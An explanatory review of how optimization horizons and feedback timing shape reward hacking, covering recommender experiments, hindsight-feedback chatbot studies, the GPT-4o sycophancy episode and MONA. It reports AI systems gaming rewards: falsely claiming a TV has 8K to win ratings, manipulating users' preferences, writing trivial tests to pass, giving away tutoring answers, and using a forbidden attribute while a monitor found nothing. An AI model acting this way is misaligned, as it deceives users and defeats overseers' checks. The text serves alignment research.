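With a horizon of one step, the agent can't influence the person. With two to five steps it can, but it gains nothing by doing so. Influence increases its reward only when the horizon is six to fifteen steps. Lengthening the horizon from four steps to ten would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, and lengthening it again to twenty would remove that incentive. The theorem doesn't apply because the average reward after influence eventually falls below 1.

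In Samiei and colleagues' fork, the agent's choice also switched twice as the discount factor rose, even though there was no one to influence. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the agent benefits from influence at every odd horizon and at no even one, but they don't expect to find such cases in practice.

The paper concludes that changing the horizon isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. Its examples prove this, because one failure with a short horizon and one with a long horizon are enough to disprove a general rule. They don't show how often each kind of influence occurs among real users. To choose a horizon for a real system, a designer would need to know which kinds of influence are possible, how long each takes to raise the score, and whether the harm it causes ever lowers the score.

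### Agents that look further ahead than intended

Even a designer who has good reasons to choose a one-step horizon may not get one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with very simple agents that had a discount factor of 0. Each agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

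| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. This increases total discounted reward only if the discount factor is above 0.5, so an agent that ignores the future should always defect. Cooperation was harmless here, but it showed that training had rewarded giving up reward now to get more later. In a recommender system, the same behavior could mean changing users so that they are easier to please later.

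With a simple learning method, the agents almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop and trained 10, 100 or 1,000 agents in parallel. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changed every agent's learning rate. Although the rewards and the discount factor of 0 had not changed, many agents now cooperated, especially in large groups with short intervals between rounds of copying.

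An agent's reward depends partly on its previous action, and most agents tend to repeat their actions. Steady cooperators therefore earn 0 and steady defectors earn −0.5. An agent can gain by defecting once after it has cooperated, but one that keeps defecting soon falls behind. The outer loop compares whole agents instead of single actions, so it can favour those that have been cooperating. It did so even when it intervened after every step.

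Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the possible causes. In one, the outer loop used a different method that maximized the total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that optimizing over a longer period is enough to cause cooperation.

The other experiment had no outer loop. The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and chose actions at random a tenth of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, they learned to cooperate most of the time. Because an agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating. Cooperation can then look as good as defection even to an agent that only compares immediate rewards. This failure required the agents to start with a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting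 and with their previous action set to cooperation. Otherwise, they always learned to defect.

The proposed remedy was context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever agent arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was groups of 10 agents with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation.

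It didn't work in a more complex simulation of a news site. The site had ten types of user and ten types of article, and a small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in its topic and affected how likely they were to come back. When an outer loop repeatedly copied the most accurate of 20 networks, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The outer loop increased these changes only once accuracy was above about 60%, so weaker networks may not have been able to exploit their influence on users.

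Context swapping made little difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was poorly suited to this experiment because the copies of the site drifted apart, so a recommendation that worked for the users of one copy no longer worked for those of another. The prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, had stayed the same in every copy. Real groups of users would probably differ from the start, so the news result is more relevant to real sites than the prisoner's dilemma result, although Krueger and colleagues call the simulation extremely crude.

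These experiments are old, and the agents were tiny. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single number determined the behaviour of each agent the outer loop trained. But a similar outer loop could arise without any special algorithm. Suppose a company trains several chatbots on the ratings of single replies, then keeps the one whose users return most often after a month. The training has a one-step horizon, but the company's choice favours any chatbot that happens to make people dependent on it.

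Reinforcement learning usually divides an agent's experience into episodes. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes between intuitive and incentivized episodes. The intuitive episode is the unit a designer has in mind, such as one conversation or one game. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training pushes the model to do well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the intuitive episode was one action, but the outer loop made the incentivized episode longer. A designer therefore can't determine the optimization horizon just by reading the discount factor or seeing where the conversation ends. They can check it with tests like Krueger and colleagues', which offer the agent a small reward for looking further ahead than it should.

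Carlsmith also distinguishes the period over which training rewards results from what the model ends up wanting. A model that wants a high reward within the episode doesn't necessarily want reward for all time. But a model might also acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode, and score well during training only to gain power later. Even a strictly enforced one-step horizon doesn't by itself rule out such a goal, because it limits only what training directly rewards.

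### Horizons in simulated recommender systems

In an earlier simulation, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long horizon. The simulated users started with similar preferences, which could change with what they saw. Certain changes would make their choices more predictable, which would let a recommender get more engagement from them.

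The researchers scored the items that users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The last two scores were meant to reveal unwanted changes. The researchers also trained versions of both recommenders to maximise all three scores together.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
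|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

When the recommenders were rewarded only for engagement, the long horizon produced more engagement but a lower total than the short horizon. Both recommenders pushed users away from their initial preferences and towards one small region, but the long-horizon recommender did so more strongly. When the reward included all three scores, the long horizon gave the higher total. A longer horizon made the recommender better at increasing whatever the researchers rewarded, which was harmful when the reward was a poor proxy and useful when it was a better one.

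The comparison favours the recommenders in the last two rows, because the researchers trained them on the same sum used to judge them. The better total also came with lower engagement, about 30% below that of the long-horizon recommender trained only on engagement. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate users, so the results can't show how often this happens on real sites.

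Real companies also can't observe what their users' preferences would have been under random recommendations, so the experiment used a model trained on past choices to predict how users would change. A long-horizon recommender that learned from these predictions still reached a total of 15.52 when tested on the artificial users' true preferences, while one trained on the same model for engagement alone reached 3.36.

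*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies a related idea to chatbots, predicting several kinds of user behaviour at several known delays instead of a single positive reaction. Developers who identify a reward hack can then assign a negative weight to the behaviour it relies on. This changes what the proxy includes as well as how far ahead the agent looks. Direct comparisons of horizons have also moved beyond simulated users, notably in the MONA experiments with language models.

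### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

An agent that learns from simulated users can exploit mistakes in the simulation. The simulation is a world model, meaning that it predicts what will happen after each action. Small errors in these predictions build up over many steps, so a plan that looks excellent in the model may fail in reality.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy to world models. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. When the set of available policies is rich enough, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies in their true order or treats them all as equal. The set of all policies that choose actions based only on the current situation is rich enough. The paper therefore also examines when such reversals stay small. A reversal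 is larger than ε if the worse policy scores more than ε higher in the model and the better policy scores more than ε higher in reality.

The answer depends on the model's largest error, δ. For any situation and action, δ is the most by which the model can be wrong about the probability of what comes next. It is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for one that is completely wrong somewhere. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no reversal can be larger than ε as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

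H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Suppose the designer will accept reversals of up to ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in a single step. With a model error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends the horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps. As the error approaches zero, the safe horizon grows without limit. With the largest possible error, it falls to 1 + ε, or 2 steps here.

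A simpler rule is that the horizon is safe if it is shorter than √(ε/δ). Under this rule, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long and the largest possible reversal a hundred times as large, from about 100δ to 10,000δ. The exact formula is the best possible guarantee if the designer knows only δ, but it describes the worst case, and the errors in a particular model may do much less damage. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions.

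With a discount factor of 0, errors in the world model don't affect the ranking of policies, because only the immediate reward counts. Clickbait still gets a high reward at that horizon, because the reward itself is flawed. A perfect world model puts no limit on the safe horizon, but an agent that could predict Bob's ratings perfectly would still get the most reward by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

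## Ratings given before the consequences are known

Bob's ratings rose because the system changed what he wanted. A chatbot can also earn higher ratings by changing what a user expects to happen, even if the user's wants stay the same. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) gives an example in which a simulated customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The cheapest one listed as 8K cost $1,438. Another cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it, which at that moment seemed to be a bargain.

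Developers use such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers or conversations, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If they rate advice before acting on it, a false promise looks as good as a true one, and often better. Training can therefore teach a chatbot to exaggerate good points and leave out bad ones, even if nobody intended it to mislead.

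### What an immediate rating measures

The value of advice depends on what happens after the user follows it. Someone who rates it immediately has to guess, using beliefs that the conversation has just shaped. Liang and colleagues compare this guess, the foresight value, with a hindsight value that uses a world model's predictions instead. In simplified notation:

Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · U(s, z)

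Hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s, z)

Here s is a possible fact about the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. The user assigns s probability b(s | z), and its probability under the world model is P(s). U(s, z) is how well things turn out for the user if s is true. It depends on z because the user's state of mind affects what they buy. In the foresight value, z also affects the probabilities, so the chatbot can raise the value just by making the user more optimistic.

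As an invented example, suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and the chance that it does is 10% under the world model. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer buys nothing and both the foresight and hindsight values are 0. If the chatbot claims 8K and the customer becomes 90% sure, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an immediate rating rewards the claim. The hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so a hindsight rating penalises it.

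This works only if the chatbot can't influence the world model as well. When the world model is a language model, the designer can leave the conversation out of its prompt. The world model's predictions may still be wrong, but what the chatbot tells the customer won't change them.

Training can still reward bad advice when the world model's predictions are wrong. If the model had put the chance of 8K at 60%, the false claim would have had a hindsight value of 0.2, and training would have encouraged the chatbot to sell that television. Although the chatbot can't distort the forecast, it can steer customers towards whatever the forecast overrates.

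Liang and colleagues also work out how much of the aftermath a rater needs to see. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the comparison between two conversations can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and R = 1, the largest error is 9 if the rater sees no later steps, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. Hindsight therefore has to be much longer when distant consequences matter more.

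As N grows, the rater's choices get arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw every consequence. The proof assumes that raters usually prefer the better result and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. It doesn't cover tampering with the rater, or how much harder learning becomes when luck affects the results.

### Simulating the outcome before asking for a rating

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates the consequences of an action and trains on hindsight feedback, a rating given after the rater has seen the real or simulated consequences. Simulation is useful because waiting for real customers to regret their purchases would be slow, and giving them bad advice on purpose would be hard to justify. An immediate rating of advice is closer to foresight approval, in which the rater judges how useful an action seems for the future without seeing what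 followed.

The method has five steps:

1. The chatbot answers a customer's questions about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves without buying.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
4. A rater who knows the outcomes compares two such shopping trips and chooses the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that led to the preferred trip.

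The comparison group, trained by ordinary RLHF, skipped the third step. In the main experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the world model and the rater. A separate test compared it with people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. It preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

Customers with partial hindsight learn only about the product they bought, while those with full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call "oracle" hindsight, also learn about the others. In one failure of partial hindsight, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Options A and B both had adjustable racks, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only option A was suitable. The customer bought it and the racks did adjust,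 so the customer saw no sign of having overpaid by $180. With full hindsight, the customer would have learned about the cheaper machine.

### Results in simulated shops

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its "true utility". A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The $950 dishwasher therefore scores 770/950, or about 0.81, and the $770 one would have scored 1.

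The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops, Italian restaurants or data science courses. In each conversation, the chatbot was given three options with prices and eight features, some of them unspecified, and the customer had to ask the chatbot about them. Training used 10,000 comparisons per setting.

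The table gives the shopping results for a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. In PPO, the chatbot writes new answers during training and a learned reward model scores them. In DPO, it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
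| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. On average, customers would have done better to leave without buying anything, yet their satisfaction ratings were close to the maximum. Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO lets the chatbot keep looking for new answers that the reward model overrates.

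The small world model predicted outcomes less accurately than the large one, but training with it still produced positive utility. This fits the theory that a forecast can be useful despite its errors if the chatbot can't influence it. The forecasts were also easy, since most were about whether a product had a listed feature.

In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility. The effects of the shopping training also carried over to other tasks. On a test of spotting made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before the training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with hindsight. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

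### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding. The researchers had generated the chatbots' replies beforehand.

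Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 straight after their decision. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
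| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference, and might have released the worse one. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases. For the chatbot trained to score well on immediate ratings, the ratings had no significant correlation with purchase quality, so they were nearly useless for judging it, as Goodhart's law would predict.

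The differences are large, but the statistical tests probably make them look more certain than they are. Ten people who used the same chatbot in the same scenario drew on the same prepared answers, so the study sampled ten situations rather than a hundred independent conversations. Still, the hindsight-trained chatbot was fairly consistently better across those situations.

People who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of buying a suitable television could lower their true utility by up to a full point without their finding out. Showing them what they had turned down would fix this, but waiting longer before the second rating wouldn't.

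The median session took just under five minutes. Nobody spent their own money or lived with the product, and no unrelated events had time to affect the outcome. The study therefore shows the benefit of asking for a rating after the outcome is known, but not of a long measurement lag. If the researchers had waited a month and told buyers nothing, the second rating would have been no better informed than the first.

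The effects of advice about a career or an illness can take years to appear, and simulating those years is much harder than looking up a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. Waiting for real consequences also gives a chatbot time to change the person who will later judge it, as the system did with Bob.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

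On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's general instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

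OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a longer account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked helpful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

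One would expect this mechanism from the RLHS experiments, but OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test that separated the effect of the new ratings from that of the other changes. Flattery can also please people without raising false expectations about anything they plan to do. The episode is better evidence that immediate approval is a poor proxy than that hindsight feedback would have fixed the problem.

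Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, this version won the user tests partly because people came back more often. A return visit happens later than a thumbs-up, so if this is right, the sycophantic model also did better on a measure with a longer lag. "Long-term satisfaction" would have the same weakness if it meant only that users kept returning. The flaw became obvious within three days of the wider release, so the length of the earlier tests doesn't fully explain why they missed it.

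### Users who find out and users who don't

Hindsight feedback depends on the user noticing what went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated system picked out conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those where Claude agreed that the user was being persecuted or wrote a complete message for the user to send to a partner. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

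Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and regretted it at once. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Most of these users whom the researchers described still held the belief and expressed no regret.

This pattern fits the idea that approval falls once people see the harm. The evidence is partly circular, though, because the system often recognised harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how users would have rated different replies. The high ratings from misled users are more informative. Asking those users to rate the conversation again a month later would help only if they had discovered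 the mistake by then.

Immediate ratings may also do less damage once developers combine them with other goals. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference to the AI. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies didn't change the rate of such deference much. The reward model didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for these replies, but it didn't counteract it either. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes for users.

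### Measuring users weeks later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, but the problem group's well-being was no better than the hobby group's. The chatbot would have looked successful if the trial had measured only how many people took its advice.

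About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result. A single conversation may be too little to change someone's well-being for weeks. Longer exposure has also produced a gap between immediate and later results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a chatbot that tried to build a relationship with users put them in a slightly better mood than one that avoided doing so, by about 2.5 percentage points. This benefit faded over repeated sessions, and a month of use brought no lasting gain in well-being.

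Some harm may never show up in a rating of the chatbot, however late it is given. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The trial found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. Someone affected this way might rate the chatbot more highly over time, because human company had become worse by comparison. The trial could look for such harm because participants answered questions about their relationships as well as about the AI.

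### Training on later outcomes

These trials evaluated chatbots that already existed. Training on such outcomes is harder, because a developer would have to wait weeks after each round, and by then the chatbot's replies might have changed. The developer could instead reward an early signal that predicts the later result, the compromise Heckman and colleagues proposed for job training.

Meta trained a model to predict whether users would add a heart reaction to its chatbot's messages, and used the predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would still be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days after they started. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's share of heart reactions on the first day was associated with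 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in that period.

In a live test, the chatbot version with the largest reward for hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Before this training, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. After it, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Hearts had predicted loyalty before the chatbot was trained on them, but a farewell in the middle of a conversation gives people little reason to return. Han and colleagues found very long-term signals such as retention much harder to model directly.

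AI tutors offer a more direct test, because a developer can reward what the student achieves after the lesson. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on conversations with a simulated student about maths problems. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct answers.

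| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate, in percentage points | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Rewarded only for the student's success | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Also penalised for poor teaching (penalty of 0.75) | 25.3 | 10.6% |

The tutor that maximised the student's success mostly did so by giving away the answer. Its reward came after the consequences of the lesson, as hindsight feedback requires, but the student only had to repeat what the tutor had just written. Testing the student later on a different problem would have made giving away the answer much less useful. The researchers instead had AI judges penalise tutors that revealed answers or taught badly. The MONA experiments also showed that approval based on outcomes can bring exploits back.

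*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewarded a tutor for the predicted correctness of the student's next reply, and left studies of real students and longer-term learning to future work. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out that training and testing tutors both depend on believable simulated students. A simulated student that can copy an answer but doesn't forget it over time is a poor guide to whether a lesson will last.

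Simulation has an advantage over waiting for real results because researchers can replay the same situation with different decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains agents to run simulated businesses, where the effects of a decision may appear much later. The researchers can return a business to a morning between days 60 and 85, then run four continuations with the same history and the same future random events. Any difference in the results then comes from the agent's decisions rather than luck, which removes much of the noise that a longer lag usually adds. However, the score measures the agent's own performance in the business, and researchers cannot replay three weeks of a real user's life to compare the effects of different advice.

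## Training agents to look only one step ahead

Hindsight feedback shows the rater what an action led to. MONA, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead uses an overseer who hasn't seen the results. It trains an agent only on the reward for its present action, and the overseer's approval is part of that reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the agent is trained only on immediate reward, while the overseer tries to take an action's later effects into account.

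The method is meant to prevent multi-step exploits that nobody would notice. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting bad behaviour and changing the reward, which works only if they can recognise the behaviour as bad. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that works even when developers can't. If the reward for a later action never counts towards an earlier one, training doesn't reward the agent for setting up an exploit, whether or not anyone would have caught it.

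### From the full horizon to a single step

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … up to the end of the episode

MONA replaces this with

r₀ + A₀

where A₀ is the overseer's foresight approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model. Approval gives the agent a reason to take steps that are useful only later.

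An agent can learn long plans under either ordinary training or MONA. Ordinary training passes rewards back from the end of the task to the actions that led there, so it can reinforce a plan that no human understands. MONA reinforces each step of a plan only if that step earns an immediate reward or looks useful to the overseer.

There is also a version between the two, which counts the next M rewards and then adds approval:

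r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(M−1)·r_(M−1) + A

Here A is the overseer's approval at the end of the M steps. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the episode gives ordinary training. This objective counts rewards within the M steps at or close to full value and leaves out all later rewards, whereas a discount factor reduces rewards gradually the further away they are.

When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the cutoff can still indirectly influence how the agent learns to choose its present action. They train the agent's later actions, and some of those actions affect the present action's reward total. Farquhar and colleagues find the consequences hard to predict, but expect them to be milder than those of optimizing the whole episode directly.

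### When blocking the camera pays

A small simulated world shows why the number of steps matters. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The researchers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can exploit this setup by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole undetected, and then pushing in the first.

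To give invented step counts, suppose the agent needs 6 steps to push in one box as intended. If it blocks the camera first, the first box goes in at step 12 and the second at step 18. Without approval or discounting, the rewards within each horizon are:

| Horizon, in steps | Pushing in one box | Blocking the camera first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
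| 17 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 1.82 |

An agent that looks fewer than 6 steps ahead sees no reward worth working for. With a horizon of 6 to 17 steps, it does what the researchers want, and with a horizon of 18 or more, it gains by blocking the camera. The exact step counts don't change which plan earns more over a whole episode, because even an exploit that took all 50 steps would earn 1.50, while a single box can earn at most 0.99.

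A horizon of ten steps would therefore work well here without approval, but a designer could choose it safely only if they knew the length of the exploit. MONA keeps the horizon at one step and uses approval to guide the agent. The researchers calculated this approval from an ideal reward, which gave 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They worked out the best policy under that reward, then set the approval for each action to the value of the resulting situation under that policy.

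In the invented case, a step towards the intended goal leaves 5 more steps, so its approval is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Subtracting the 0.01 penalty for taking a step gives 0.94. A first step towards blocking the camera moves the agent away from the goal and leaves 7 steps, so its total is 0.93 − 0.01 = 0.92. The one-step agent chooses the first option because it compares only these two totals, which don't include the extra point for a second box.

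The experiment gave the same result. The one-step agent pushed in a single box, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera, even when the errors were large. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it blocked the camera less often than with very unreliable approval.

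In another version the boxes were partly see-through, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, it learned the exploit only at longer horizons. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers won't know how complicated a real exploit is and would therefore have to choose a cautious horizon.

An agent might also avoid an exploit only because it never discovers one. To check this, the researchers started with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA training stopped the network from blocking the camera and taught it to push in one box.

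### Why the incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues also analyze these incentives using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. They prove that an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training.

Under ordinary training, an action affects every later situation in the episode, and each of those situations affects a reward that counts for the action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of them, including the state of a camera that matters only ten steps later. Under MONA, only the action's immediate reward and its approval count. Later situations and rewards affect neither, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

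The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by persuading a human rater that an action is better than it is. The proof concerns only what training rewards, so it can't guarantee that an agent will never carry out a multi-step exploit. The agent might carry out the first half of an exploit because it looks useful for other reasons, and then be one step away from the reward. In the grid, a one-step agent that happened to stand behind the second box with the hole in front of it would still earn a point by pushing.

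### Tests on language models

Two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. In both, the agent acted twice per episode. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second action also trained the first. These comparisons isolate the effect of the optimization horizon better than most studies, which change the horizon and the feedback together.

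The first experiment used the programming task in which an agent writes tests and then a program to pass them. The researchers assembled 1,149 Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty reliable tests. The model was already so good at such problems that training could hardly have improved it, so they told the agent that it was a bad programmer.

Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, and the reward for this had a tenth of the weight of the score for passing them. In an example with invented pass rates, a program passes 70% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of an easy set, and both sets are correct. Without the smaller rewards for length and format, the total is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 with the thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with the easy ones, so ordinary training favours easy tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns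 0.1 in either case, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on self-written tests and lower on the reliable tests.

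MONA didn't reward the agent for writing thorough tests either, so the result probably depends partly on how the model wrote tests before training. An overseer who also rated test coverage would have given the agent a reason to write thorough tests.

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at it. The applications were invented so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A decision that matched the records earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

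Ordinary agents scored well above 0.4, although the monitor almost never found anything to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that nationality, the forbidden attribute, still influenced their decisions. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect them. Each method had five training runs.

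The monitor made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its effect, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality openly. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. So a lack of flags from a monitor is weak evidence that an agent is ignoring a forbidden attribute, even if nobody has trained the agent to evade the monitor.

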